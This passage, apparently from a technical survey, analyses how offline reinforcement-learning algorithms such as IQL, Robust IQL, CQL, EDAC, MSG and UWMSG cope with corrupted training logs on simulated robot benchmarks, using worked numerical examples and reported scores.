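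Yang and colleagues trained IQL for 3 million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, then calculated the kurtosis of its targets from 2,048 samples. Next-state corruption raised the kurtosis sharply compared with clean data, while reward corruption had little effect on the distribution.

The contrast arises because the false rewards, though large, are bounded and common, and kurtosis is high only when extreme values are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the clean targets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50. Adding a uniform error between −30 and 30 to 30 percent of them raises the kurtosis from 3 to only 3.004. If the clean targets did not vary at all, the kurtosis would still be only 6.

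The effect of a false next state has no such limit, because it depends on the value the critic assigns to that state. But if the altered 30 percent of targets came from a much wider normal distribution, the kurtosis could not exceed 10. A much higher kurtosis would mean that a small fraction of the altered next states produces most of the extreme targets.

Kurtosis is also an unstable measure. A single extreme target among 2,048 otherwise identical ones would give a kurtosis of more than 2,000.

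Pooling the targets from many states is also a problem, because the critic has to average the targets of similar state-action pairs, not of the whole log. In a deterministic simulator, a single pair has only one correct target for a given value function. Random reward corruption then gives that pair's targets a kurtosis of about 6, even if the kurtosis of the pooled targets stays near 3. The differences between the targets and the critic's estimates would better indicate the errors that affect training.

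### The Huber loss

A squared loss lets one extreme target outweigh many reasonable ones. Yang and colleagues replace it, when training Q, with the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics. For a difference x between the target and the estimate, they define it as:

- x² / (2δ), if |x| is at most δ
- |x| − δ/2, if |x| is greater than δ

With a squared loss, a target's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, while with the Huber loss it grows only until that distance reaches δ and then stays constant.

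Suppose five similar transitions have targets of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −90. Minimizing the squared loss gives their mean, −10, which is far from all five. With δ = 1, the Huber estimate is 9.75. Each of the four good targets is 0.25 above this estimate, so together they pull it up with a force of 1. The bad target pulls it down with the maximum force, which is also 1, so these balance. If the bad target were −9,000, the estimate would still be 9.75.

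In the four-state example, the same loss gives the step from B a value of 7.67 instead of −18.63, and the target for the step from A becomes 6.90, close to the correct 7.29. Some bias remains and can accumulate over many steps. When 30 percent of the records are far too low and the rest agree, the estimate is 0.43δ too low. If this happened at every step, the total error at γ = 0.99 would approach 43δ.

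The Huber loss treats a false extreme target the same as a true but rare one. If an action really leads to disaster one time in five, −10 is the correct value and 9.75 is a dangerous overestimate. This matters less on the simulated robots, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Whether heavy tails cause the failure

Yang and colleagues found that higher kurtosis in the value targets generally went with lower returns. This is a correlation across a few datasets, and they measured the targets only after training. A critic that had failed for some other reason could also have been producing extreme values by then, so the heavy tails may partly result from the failure.

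They also argue that heavy tails increase the corruption measure ζᵢ in their IQL theorem and so loosen its bound. But ζᵢ already covers every possible value function, so heavy tails in the critic's actual targets cannot change it.

Adding the Huber loss to IQL provides stronger evidence because it changes how the critic responds to extreme targets. Yang and colleagues report that it significantly improves performance under next-state corruption. This supports the view that large target errors cause much of the performance loss. It doesn't show that the errors have to be rare, because the Huber loss limits the influence of all large errors, whether or not they make the distribution heavy-tailed. In the ablations of Robust IQL, the improved algorithm that the next sections examine, the Huber loss also helped against reward corruption, which barely changes the pooled distribution.

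The benefit of the Huber loss may also be specific to corrupted data. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ceron and Castro in which the Huber loss did not outperform the squared loss on MinAtar, a set of simplified arcade games.

He and colleagues also adopt the heavy-tail explanation, but they plot the kurtosis of policies instead of value targets, so their plots don't test it directly. Their scores before online training still reproduce IQL's weakness. With randomly corrupted next states, IQL scored 37.1 on HalfCheetah, 14.9 on Walker2d and 0.8 on Hopper. Its average of 17.6 is close to the benchmark's. Robust IQL averaged 55.5 in the same test, but it includes two changes besides the Huber loss, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of that loss alone.

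A direct test would add errors of equal variance to the targets, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution in one run and a bounded distribution in another. If heavy tails cause IQL to fail, it should fail only in the first run. If it failed in both, the size of the errors would matter more than their distribution.

### Two conflicting accounts of δ

Yang and colleagues describe δ in two incompatible ways. In their equation, a small δ makes the loss behave like the absolute error |x| almost everywhere, which gives strong protection against outliers. In their appendix on hyperparameters, they state the reverse, that a small δ makes the loss resemble the squared loss and a large δ makes it more robust.

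One possible explanation is that the δ in the experiments is the reciprocal of the one in the equation. For the targets 10, 10, 10, 10 and −90, the two readings give these estimates:

| Reported δ | Loss changes at δ, as in the equation | Loss changes at 1/δ, one reading of the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.98 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 3 | 9.25 | 9.92 |

The published settings fit the appendix better than the equation. Under random corruption on the three robots, Yang and colleagues use δ = 0.1 for corrupted states and 1 or 3 for corrupted next states. If the equation applied, these settings would give the strongest protection against outliers for corrupted states and weaker protection for corrupted next states, where they consider outliers the main problem. They also found that δ = 0.1 gave results closest to those of plain IQL, as expected from the appendix.

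This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The instructions Yang and colleagues published with their code do not define δ, so anyone reusing the settings needs to check the loss function itself. If the reciprocal explanation is correct, the ambiguity has no effect at δ = 1, the value they use in most of their adversarial experiments.

### What Lemma 5 guarantees

Yang and colleagues justify the Huber loss with a result they call Lemma 5. It takes the value function V as fixed and assumes that every recorded target equals the correct one plus noise that averages zero. The noise can be heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance, but the average of |noise|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν > 0. With N transitions, the largest error in the estimated Q then shrinks at the following rate, up to a constant:

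N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2))

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if ν is at least 1, and 1,000 times as much if ν = 0.5, where the exponent is −1/3. In both cases, the error approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

Adversarial next-state corruption violates the zero-average assumption. Random corruption can too, because noise that averages zero in the state can still change the average value. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 100 to an upright robot and 80 to one leaning slightly to either side. Noise that tilts the recorded robot left or right with equal probability leaves the average posture upright but lowers the average value by 20. More data would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

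The printed assumption is also stricter than Yang and colleagues probably intended, because it requires the noise to average zero for each combination of s, a and s'. With all three fixed and the reward correct, the target is a single number, so the noise would have to be exactly zero. Requiring it to average zero for each pair of s and a would make more sense.

The proof treats every state-action pair as a separate category and relies on an existing theorem about Huber regression with a suitable δ. In the simulated robot data, an exact pair normally has only one record. When each pair is fitted separately, the Huber and squared losses therefore both return that record's target, even if it is corrupted. The practical benefit must come from the network fitting similar pairs together, which the proof does not cover.

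When the noise is lopsided, as in the example of the rare disaster, an estimate with a fixed δ generally does not converge to the mean, however large the dataset. δ has to grow with N to recover the mean from such data, but the experiments use fixed values.

### Heavy-tailed rewards and corruption together

Other research addresses rewards that are heavy-tailed even when the log is accurate. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a smoothed Huber loss in temporal-difference learning to handle both outliers and heavy-tailed rewards. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) uses the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. According to the paper, heavy-tailed rewards can worsen overestimation because a poor action is more likely to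 have a high average by chance.

*Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest contrast with Lemma 5. It studies heavy-tailed rewards and corruption together, in a setting with a limited number of states and actions and episodes of H steps. An attacker can inspect the log and replace a share c of the rewards and next states recorded for each state-action pair at each step.

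Their algorithm estimates rewards with a trimmed mean. It uses half of the recorded rewards to set a lower and an upper cutoff, moves any value in the other half that lies outside the cutoffs to the nearer one, and then averages that half. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the error is:

σ · c^(ν/(1+ν)) + σ · N^(−ν/(1+ν))

σ measures the spread of the rewards, N is the number of recorded rewards, and ν lies between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks with more data, but the first does not. With c = 0.01, the first term is 0.1σ if ν = 1 and about 0.22σ if ν = 0.5, so heavier tails make the same amount of corruption more harmful. Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. Lemma 5 has no such permanent error because it assumes that the noise averages to zero.

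A permanent error in the rewards does not always lead to a worse policy. Chen and colleagues define the action gap as the smallest loss from choosing a suboptimal action in any state that an optimal policy can reach. If the total bias from corruption is smaller than this gap, their algorithm finds an optimal policy with enough data. For example, if the best action is worth 5 and the next best is worth 4, an error of 0.3 in each estimate cannot reverse their order.

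This guarantee requires c to be below 1/32, or about 3 percent, so it does not cover the benchmark, where the main experiments corrupt 30 percent of the transitions. The constant in front of the first term is also at least 128, so the bound is useful only for very small amounts of corruption.

Chen and colleagues use an ordinary average for the next states, even though the attacker can falsify those too. This works because their value estimates lie between 0 and H, so false next states can shift the average by at most cH, which is 0.1 when H = 10 and c = 0.01. IQL's network has no such built-in limit, so a false next state can produce an extreme target.

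Limiting the critic's output to the range of possible returns might therefore remove the most extreme targets without a Huber loss, but Yang and colleagues do not report this test. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) provides some support for the idea in simpler models. It also uses a trimmed mean and finds that, when the clean values have known bounds, using those bounds as the cutoffs reduces the error that corruption causes. A limit would not correct false values inside the permitted range, which is wide on Hopper because an expert earning about 3.2 per step has a discounted return of around 320.

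Methods designed for heavy tails may also need adjustment to handle corruption. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) studies problems where each decision has an immediate reward and no next state. Earlier Huber methods for these problems set their parameters for heavy-tailed noise alone. The new algorithm changes both the loss threshold and the error scale to account for corruption as well.

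## Pessimistic critics and Q-ensembles under corruption

IQL limits the harm from a bad critic by choosing only among logged actions. CQL, EDAC and MSG instead train the policy to choose whichever action the critic assigns the highest value, and rely on pessimism to keep the critic from overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions.

This makes the critic's errors more dangerous. If a critic correctly rates 99 actions at 5 and rates one at 20 that should also be 5, its average error is only 0.15, but a policy that maximizes the estimate will always choose the overrated action. Researchers call this exploiting the critic.

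### Three kinds of pessimism

CQL adds a penalty to the critic's usual squared error. In the form given in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, the loss is:

(Q(s, a) − target)² + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

The averages are over the states in the log, and the policy approximates the one that maximizes the current critic. The penalty applies regardless of how uncertain the critic's estimates are.

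EDAC bases its pessimism on uncertainty. It trains N critics on one shared target, and its policy maximizes the lowest of their estimates:

- Target: r + γ × minⱼ Qⱼ(s', a'), where the policy chooses a'
- Policy: maximize minⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

Both lines also contain a term from SAC that rewards randomness in the policy. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is about m − 0.6σ for two networks, m − 1.6σ for 10 and m − 3.0σ for 500. The penalty is therefore larger where the networks' estimates vary more, and An and colleagues found that they vary much more for random actions than for logged ones.

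Critic networks can also agree by chance. Suppose two critics give a logged action of 0.5 a value of 10, and both estimates rise by 4 per unit of action. At 0.7 both predict 10.8, so taking the minimum does not lower the estimate. If one estimate fell by 4 per unit instead, the minimum would be 9.2. EDAC's diversity term penalizes similar slopes across critics.

MSG gives each critic its own target and applies the pessimism only when it trains the policy:

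- Target for critic i: r + γQᵢ(s', a')
- Policy: maximize the mean of the estimates minus k times their standard deviation

The second expression is called a lower confidence bound. *Why So Pessimistic?* uses k = 4 or 8 in its maze experiments. By the approximation above, a minimum over about 19,000 networks would be as pessimistic as k = 4.

MSG uses separate targets because when all the critics train on the same pessimistic target, the penalty can turn into a bonus after several value updates. This happened in 221 of 1,000 random simulations in the same paper. MSG can also include a penalty like CQL's, which helped when the logged data was narrow or when small deviations were harmful, as on Hopper and Walker2d.

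These methods work well on clean data. MSG reached the goal in 72.6 percent of attempts on one large AntMaze dataset, compared with a published 39.6 percent for IQL. EDAC had an average score of 83.1 on the three medium-replay datasets in its original paper.

### How a false record gets past the penalty

The Q-networks in an ensemble give different value estimates for an action mainly when the dataset contains little information about it. Every network trains on the same records, so a record of that action brings their estimates together, even if the record is false.

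Suppose 90 percent of the logged actions in some state are A and 10 percent are B. The correct value is 8 for A and 7 for B, but false rewards raise B's average target to 11. With enough records, all of EDAC's critics learn a value near 11 for B. Their minimum is then also near 11, so the policy always chooses B.

CQL's penalty doesn't depend on disagreement. If the critic fits the two actions separately, the policy settles at the mixture where their penalized values are equal, or at a single action if one remains better throughout. For this example, the CQL loss gives the following results:

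| Penalty weight α | Chance that the policy chooses B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 15% |

As α grows, the policy's probability of choosing B approaches 10 percent, the frequency of B in the log. CQL therefore behaves more like behavior cloning as its penalty increases. This protects it from false values but also keeps it from improving much on the logged behavior.

### Why EDAC tolerates random action noise

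EDAC averaged 77.1 on the medium-replay data with randomly corrupted actions, ahead of IQL's 63.3, but about 1 with corrupted states or next states. Yang and colleagues don't explain this contrast, so the following explanation is an inference, though it can be tested against other results in their paper.

Action corruption leaves the states, rewards and next states correct, and only assigns a correct target to a nearby action instead of the one taken. If the dataset contains many different actions, the critic learns a smoothed version of the true values, and the best action can stay the same.

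Suppose an action a is worth 10 − 20(a − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5. The actions are spread evenly over the relevant range, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At c = 0.3 and ε = 1, the noise lowers the average target for every action by 0.72. The maximum stays at 0.5, so a policy that maximizes the critic still finds it. EDAC also never copies the false action labels.

If this account is right, EDAC should do worse when the log contains a narrower range of actions. Suppose every true action in a state is 0.5. The noise then produces records of actions as high as 1.1, all with a target of 10, although an action of 1.1 is really worth 2.8. The log has no correct records of these higher actions to offset the false ones. Because the networks train on the false records, they also disagree less about these actions, and the penalty shrinks.

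The medium-expert data allow a rough test, since half of each dataset comes from a single expert. The clean scores below come from An and colleagues and the corrupted ones from Yang and colleagues:

| Robot | Medium-replay, clean → corrupted actions | Medium-expert, clean → corrupted actions |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 61.3 → 47.4 | 106.3 → 45.4 |
| Walker2d | 87.1 → 83.2 | 114.7 → 48.4 |
| Hopper | 101.0 → 100.8 | 110.7 → 23.5 |
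| Average (arithmetic) | 83.1 → 77.1 | 110.6 → 39.1 |

EDAC loses 7 percent of its score on the medium-replay data and 65 percent on the medium-expert data. IQL, which averages the noisy labels instead of searching for the best action, scores 93.0 on the corrupted medium-expert data. Both results fit the explanation. However, the clean and corrupted scores come from different papers, so some of the loss on medium-expert may be due to different training settings. A clean run with Yang and colleagues' settings would measure how much of the loss they cause.

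The account also predicts that errors in a consistent direction do more harm than random ones, because they don't blur the values symmetrically. Adversarial action corruption did lower EDAC's average score to 33.4.

Doubling the random noise lowers EDAC's score sharply on Hopper but only slightly on Walker2d. Wider noise should eventually obscure the difference between good and bad actions, but the explanation doesn't account for why this happens so much sooner on Hopper.

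### Why state and next-state corruption are worse

When states are corrupted, the policy trains on some false inputs. Behavior cloning has no critic, so its results show the effect of these inputs alone, and its average score falls only from 23.8 to 21.5. EDAC's score falls from about 83 on clean data to 1.0, so most of its loss must involve the critic.

Blurring probably does more harm across states than across actions. A state has more features, and a small difference in one of them can separate a robot that is recovering its balance from one that is falling. A critic that blurs these states together will rank actions the same way in both. The policy is also trained to maximize the critic's value at altered states that could never occur, where almost every action is unfamiliar, and the network can generalize those choices to real states.

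Maximizing the critic seems to make a bad critic much more damaging. In the IQL ablation described earlier, replacing weighted imitation with maximization lowered the score to near zero. But maximization can't be the only cause of such low scores, because SQL learns by weighted imitation and also scores close to zero with corrupted states.

Next-state corruption directly affects EDAC's target. At a false next state, the critics have to extrapolate, so their estimates can differ widely, and the shared target uses the lowest one. If ten critics' estimates at the false next states are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 20, the minimum is about 31 too low. If 30 percent of next states at each step are false, the accumulated error with γ = 0.99 exceeds 900, compared with an expert's discounted return of about 320 on Hopper.

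The same thing happened on a smaller scale in IQL, which uses the lower of two value estimates. Yang and colleagues found that taking the minimum kept lowering the values on Hopper until they became extremely negative.

MSG computes a separate target for each network instead of taking a minimum across them, yet it averages only 7.2 with randomly corrupted next states. Separate targets prevent one network's low estimate from spreading directly to the others, but they don't correct the false next state, and each network's own error still propagates to earlier states.

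### Why CQL does better than the ensembles

CQL also trains its policy to maximize a critic, but it averages 35.5 across all four kinds of random corruption, compared with 23.5 for EDAC and 17.0 for MSG. The two-action example suggests that CQL does better because it continues to favor common logged actions even when false records make another action look better, while an ensemble penalty disappears once the networks agree.

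An and colleagues measured how far each algorithm's actions were from the logged actions on clean data and found that EDAC chose from a wider range of actions than CQL. This helps EDAC when its critic is accurate, but staying close to the logged actions should be safer when the critic is wrong and those actions are correct.

The medium-replay results mostly follow this pattern. CQL beats EDAC when states, rewards or next states are randomly corrupted, which leaves the logged actions unchanged, but EDAC does better when the actions are corrupted.

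On the medium-expert data, CQL wins even with corrupted actions, by 86.7 to 39.1. This is consistent with the explanation, because random noise around an expert's actions leaves their average close to the right one. But it means that predicting the result requires knowing what the log contains as well as how closely an algorithm follows it.

CQL's penalty offers less protection against corrupted next states. It changes the relative values of actions within a state but does not correct the value target. Under this corruption, CQL scores 29.2 on HalfCheetah and about zero on Walker2d and Hopper.

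MSG would be a good way to test this account because it already has an optional penalty of the same kind. Increasing that penalty while keeping the ensemble unchanged should improve its scores under state and reward corruption. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Uncertainty weighting

Ye and Yang tried to make an ensemble method tolerate corruption by changing how it trains the critic. Their algorithm gives less weight to logged records whose values are uncertain.

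The theoretical version, called CR-PEVI, assigns each record a weight:

w = min(1, κ/u)

Here u is the uncertainty of the record's state-action pair, and κ is a threshold. To measure u, the algorithm considers all pairs of value functions that the model could represent. It looks for two that differ as much as possible at this state-action pair while differing little over the rest of the weighted data:

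u(z) = largest value of |f(z) − f'(z)| / √(λ + Σ wⱼ(f(zⱼ) − f'(zⱼ))²)

z stands for a state and action together, and λ is a constant that keeps the ratio finite. If the rest of the data say a lot about the value at z, any two functions that differ there must also differ elsewhere, and u is small.

The weights depend on the uncertainties, which in turn depend on the weights, so the algorithm computes both iteratively. It starts with every weight equal to 1, then alternates between computing the uncertainties and updating the weights. It stops when no weight changes by more than a factor of two in a round, which Ye and Yang prove is accurate enough for their guarantee.

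For example, in a log with separate categories, a state-action pair with n records of equal weight w has u = 1/√(nw) if λ is ignored. With κ = 0.1, a pair with 100 or more records keeps a weight of 1. For a pair with 25 records, the exact solution is w = 0.25 and u = 0.4, compared with u = 0.2 without weighting.

All 25 records get the same weight, so their average target doesn't change. The weighting instead makes the algorithm more pessimistic about this pair, because CR-PEVI subtracts a penalty proportional to u. For rare pairs the penalty is proportional to ζ/n, where ζ is the total corruption in the log. An attacker who concentrated all the corruption on n targets could shift their average by ζ/n. When a model shares parameters between different pairs, the weights also reduce the influence of a rare record on estimates for other pairs.

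CR-PEVI then works backward from the last step of an episode to the first. At each step it computes the weights, fits the values by weighted regression, subtracts the penalty and chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

### What the guarantee covers

For n episodes of H steps, Ye and Yang bound the loss in expected return, up to constants and logarithmic factors, by:

H√(ln N / (Cn)) + ζ/(Cn)

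N measures the size of the function class, and C measures how well the data cover the problem. The first term is the error from limited data, and the second is the error from corruption.

If ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption doesn't change the order of the total error. Ordinary least squares lacks this guarantee, because a few false targets at rarely seen state-action pairs can shift the fitted function substantially.

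C must be above zero, so any two functions that differ somewhere must also differ noticeably on average over the data. In a linear problem with d features, C is at best about 1/d. The model must also be able to represent the values that arise at every step. The algorithm requires the value of ζ, although Ye and Yang adjust the threshold by trial in their experiments.

The guarantee is largely uninformative at the benchmark's corruption rate. Ye and Yang scale rewards so that an episode's return lies between 0 and 1. If corruption shifts the targets of 30 percent of the records by 0.1 each in episodes of 1,000 steps, ζ/n is 30, which is 30 times the largest possible return.

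Their theory also uses a different model of corruption. The adversary alters rewards and next states during data collection, so later steps in the trajectory follow from the altered ones. The recorded states and actions remain correct, so the theorem does not cover state or action corruption in the benchmark's sense.

### UWMSG and its own experiments

The practical version, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), trains 10 critics with separate targets. It uses the standard deviation of their value estimates as its measure of uncertainty and divides a record's loss by that number when it is above 1, so a record with a standard deviation of 5 gets a fifth of its usual weight. Setting every weight to 1 turns UWMSG into MSG, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the weighting.

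Ye and Yang tested random and adversarial corruption of rewards and next states on the three robots, with 10 seeds. UWMSG's average return was 2,212.8, which they describe as a 104 percent improvement over MSG's 1,083.6. EDAC averaged 630.0, and SAC-N, which is EDAC without the diversity term, averaged 607.1.

That figure depends heavily on HalfCheetah, because it is based on average raw returns and HalfCheetah's are the largest. HalfCheetah accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. UWMSG's average return is 195 percent higher than MSG's on HalfCheetah, 81 percent higher on Walker2d and 29 percent higher on Hopper.

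UWMSG's largest gain over MSG came on HalfCheetah with adversarially corrupted next states, where UWMSG scored 4,144 and MSG scored −87. With random rewards, also on HalfCheetah, UWMSG scored 7,300 and MSG scored 4,340 ± 3,959. The wide spread suggests that some MSG runs worked and others failed. EDAC and SAC-N, which don't use UWMSG's weighting, scored 7,128 and 7,358, so the weighting brought MSG up to their level. But on Walker2d and Hopper, EDAC and SAC-N collapsed under nearly every kind of corruption tested, while UWMSG kept a usable policy.

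### The re-runs

Yang and colleagues later tested UWMSG on their benchmark. Rui Yang and Tong Zhang are authors of both papers, so this is not an independent check, but the results are less favorable to UWMSG. These are averages over the three robots, with MSG's score before each arrow and UWMSG's after it:

| Corruption | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
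| Random | 2.1 → 5.0 | 38.3 → 65.7 | 20.3 → 55.6 | 7.2 → 9.6 | 17.0 → 34.0 |
| Adversarial | 6.7 → 8.3 | 21.9 → 26.9 | 26.6 → 40.1 | −0.3 → 4.6 | 13.7 → 20.0 |

The weighting doubles MSG's average score under random corruption. Almost all of the gain comes from the tests with corrupted actions or rewards, and the weighting helps little when states or next states are corrupted. With random action corruption, UWMSG even scores slightly higher than IQL. Under adversarial corruption the gain is smaller, and much of it comes from Walker2d with corrupted rewards, where the score rises from 9.6 to 52.9.

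The weak result for next states is surprising, since they are one of the two elements the theory covers. Converting Ye and Yang's Hopper returns to normalized scores makes a rough comparison possible:

| Corruption on Hopper | MSG, original | UWMSG, original | MSG, re-run | UWMSG, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 50 | 63 | 24.9 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial reward | 21 | 24 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
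| Random next state | 48 | 66 | 12.4 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial next state | 23 | 29 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

UWMSG's scores under reward corruption are close in the original experiment and the re-run, but its scores under next-state corruption are far lower in the re-run. MSG, which lacks UWMSG's uncertainty weighting, also scores lower there, so an error in reimplementing the weighting is probably not the cause. The two experiments may differ in their data or amount of corruption, and stronger corruption of next states in the re-run would produce this pattern. UWMSG's robustness to corrupted next states therefore seems to depend on the test conditions.

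Yang and colleagues suggest that UWMSG's uncertainty estimates are still unstable. UWMSG did even worse in Xu and colleagues' tests on small datasets, averaging only 3.5. The small number of records could explain the low score, since the critics may be uncertain about nearly all of them and the weights would then barely distinguish between them. Another possible explanation is that corrupting whole trajectories puts a false state in about half the transitions. The result doesn't show which matters more.

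### Whether disagreement can identify false records

*Why So Pessimistic?* and An and colleagues' paper use disagreement within an ensemble to recognize unfamiliar actions, and in 2026 *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* still describes ensembles as a measure of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Detecting false records is a different task, because a record's familiarity does not determine whether it is true.

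In Ye and Yang's theory, the procedure that computes the weights receives only states and actions, so changing a record's reward or next state cannot change its weight at that step. The weights protect the estimates by limiting how much any rare record can influence them. UWMSG instead takes its weights from trained critics, whose estimates depend on the rewards and next states.

Some evidence suggests that ensemble members disagree more on corrupted records. Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble on a partly corrupted dataset and found that the gap between the mean estimate and a low quantile of the estimates was larger on the corrupted records than on the clean ones.

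A difference between averages may still be too small to sort individual records. Suppose 30 percent of the records in the log are false, and disagreement is normally distributed in both groups but averages one standard deviation higher for false records. A cutoff at the false records' average would catch half of them. It would also flag 16 percent of the true records, so about 43 percent of the flagged records would be true.

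UWMSG's weighting may help mainly by limiting the influence of noisy regions of the data, not by picking out the false records within them. If it picked out false records, it should help most with random state corruption, which often creates combinations of features that never occur together and so should be the easiest kind for an ensemble to detect. But UWMSG improves on MSG by only 3 points there. Its largest gain, 35 points, is with false rewards, which appear beside real states and actions.

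Shuffling the weights among the records would test this. If UWMSG kept its advantage over MSG, that advantage could not depend on which records received which weights. If the advantage disappeared, shuffling the weights only among records with similar states and actions would help distinguish sensitivity to false records from sensitivity to rare ones.

Ensemble disagreement may be more useful when the policy doesn't maximize the critic. Robust IQL uses a small ensemble to lower the values of uncertain records, but its policy learns by weighted imitation. It averages 60.0 under random corruption in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, versus 34.0 for UWMSG. The two algorithms differ in several other ways, including the Huber loss, so the gap can't be attributed to imitation alone.

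## How Robust IQL changes implicit Q-learning

Robust IQL (RIQL) keeps IQL's weighted imitation and its expectile loss for V. Yang and colleagues changed how the networks receive states, how the critics respond to errors, and how the algorithm combines the critics' estimates. RIQL works as follows:

1. Before training, it puts all states and next states on a common scale.
2. At each training step, it draws 256 transitions and finds Q_α(s, a), a low quantile of the estimates from K critics.
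3. It trains V(s) toward the 0.7 expectile of Q_α(s, a).
4. It trains each critic separately on the value target r + γV(s'), using the Huber loss to limit the influence of extreme targets.
5. It trains the policy to imitate each logged action with weight exp(β(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))), where β = 3.

### Scaling the states

RIQL subtracts the mean from each state feature and divides by the standard deviation. It calculates both from the corrupted log, pooling the states and next states. Pooling matters because IQL trains V on states but evaluates it at next states. With separate statistics, the same robot posture would give V slightly different inputs depending on whether it was logged as a state or a next state.

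Scaling evens out the size of the errors across features, though it doesn't remove any noise. In the invented robot state used earlier, the standard deviation is 0.2 for height and 2.0 for speed, so random corruption can change speed by ten times as much as height. After scaling, the largest possible error is about 1 for both. Yang and colleagues suggest that normalization keeps features with large values from having too much influence.

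Corruption barely changes the statistics. When 30 percent of the states contain random noise at ε = 1, only 15 percent of the pooled entries are corrupted, and the standard deviation rises by about 2.5 percent.

Normalization improved IQL in most of Yang and colleagues' tests on medium-replay and medium-expert data. They contrast this with a 2021 study by Fujimoto and Gu, which found no significant benefit from normalization in ordinary offline learning.

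### Taking the lower of two critics

Standard IQL trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to train both V and the policy. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced this technique, clipped double Q-learning, in 2018 to counter overestimation. It also lowers the value of logged actions on which the critics disagree, so the policy copies those actions less.

Yang and colleagues tested the technique by training IQL with a single critic on Hopper and Walker2d. The single-critic version did notably worse under most kinds of corruption but better under next-state corruption.

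The problem with next-state corruption is that the minimum feeds back into the value targets. If the two estimates vary independently around the correct value with a standard deviation of σ, the lower one is too low by 0.56σ on average. V is trained toward this low value and is then used in the critics' targets for the preceding state. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the total error would approach 56σ, ignoring the upward pull of the expectile. A σ of 6 would be enough to cancel an expert's discounted return of about 320 on Hopper.

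When the critics' estimates are close together, σ is small and taking their minimum lowers the value only slightly. Corrupted next states can drive the estimates apart, which would explain why IQL's values collapsed on Hopper.

### Taking a quantile of several critics

RIQL replaces the minimum of the critics' estimates with an adjustable quantile. It sorts the K estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating if the position falls between two estimates. With K = 2 and α = 0, this is the lower of the two estimates, as in standard IQL.

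Suppose five critics estimate 4, 8, 10, 11 and 12. At α = 0.1, the position is 0.1 × 4 + 1 = 1.4, so the quantile is 4 + 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 5.6. At α = 0.25, the position is 2 and the quantile is 8. The second row of the table shows what happens if the lowest estimate collapses to −40:

| Five estimates | Minimum | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 5.6 | 8 | 10 |
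| −40, 8, 10, 11, 12 | −40 | −20.8 | 8 | 10 |

With five critics, α = 0.25 ignores the lowest estimate completely, while α = 0.1 still gives it 60 percent of the weight.

The quantile can be more or less pessimistic than IQL's minimum of two critics, depending on α. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the quantile of five critics is on average 0.90 standard deviations below the mean at α = 0.1 and 0.50 below it at α = 0.25, compared with 0.56 for IQL's minimum. Yang and colleagues advise using a larger α, such as 0.25, when only the next states are corrupted. On Hopper with corrupted next states, they used α = 0.5, the median, which removes this source of pessimism.

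The quantile affects the policy through the imitation weights. Suppose two logged actions in the same state both have an average estimated value of 10. The five critics give identical estimates for the first action, but their estimates for the second have a standard deviation of 1. At α = 0.1, the second action's value falls to about 9.1, and the first action gets about 15 times the second's weight. If the estimates varied equally for both actions, both values would fall by the same amount and the relative weights wouldn't change.

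Unlike EDAC and MSG, RIQL uses disagreement to reduce the influence of actions that are in the log but may come from false records.

### Results

RIQL has a higher average score than IQL in all four sets of tests below. Each cell shows IQL's score before the arrow and RIQL's after it. The component scores are averages over the three robots or, for AntMaze, four mazes.

| Data and corruption | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Average |
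|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, random | 33.5 → 39.4 | 63.3 → 72.7 | 59.1 → 70.5 | 18.6 → 57.6 | 43.6 → 60.0 |
| Medium-replay, adversarial | 34.4 → 52.2 | 31.0 → 53.8 | 57.8 → 65.0 | 9.3 → 54.0 | 33.1 → 56.2 |
| Medium-expert, random | 55.1 → 85.7 | 93.0 → 99.7 | 94.2 → 99.1 | 83.5 → 96.5 | 81.5 → 95.3 |
| AntMaze, random | 4.8 → 20.7 | 49.0 → 47.8 | 5.6 → 33.0 | 18.1 → 36.6 | 19.4 → 34.5 |

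On the medium-replay data, RIQL's gains are largest when next states are corrupted, at 39 points under random corruption and almost 45 under adversarial corruption. On Hopper with random next-state corruption, RIQL scores 51.5, compared with 1.3 for IQL and 19.5 for BC.

State corruption remains RIQL's main weakness under random noise. On HalfCheetah, RIQL scores 27.3 with randomly corrupted states, below BC's 33.4. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution shift that corrupted states introduce.

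Strong adversarial changes to actions also greatly reduce RIQL's performance. When Yang and colleagues doubled the adversarial scale to 2, RIQL's score with corrupted actions fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. Normalizing the states does not correct false action labels, and the policy still learns by copying them.

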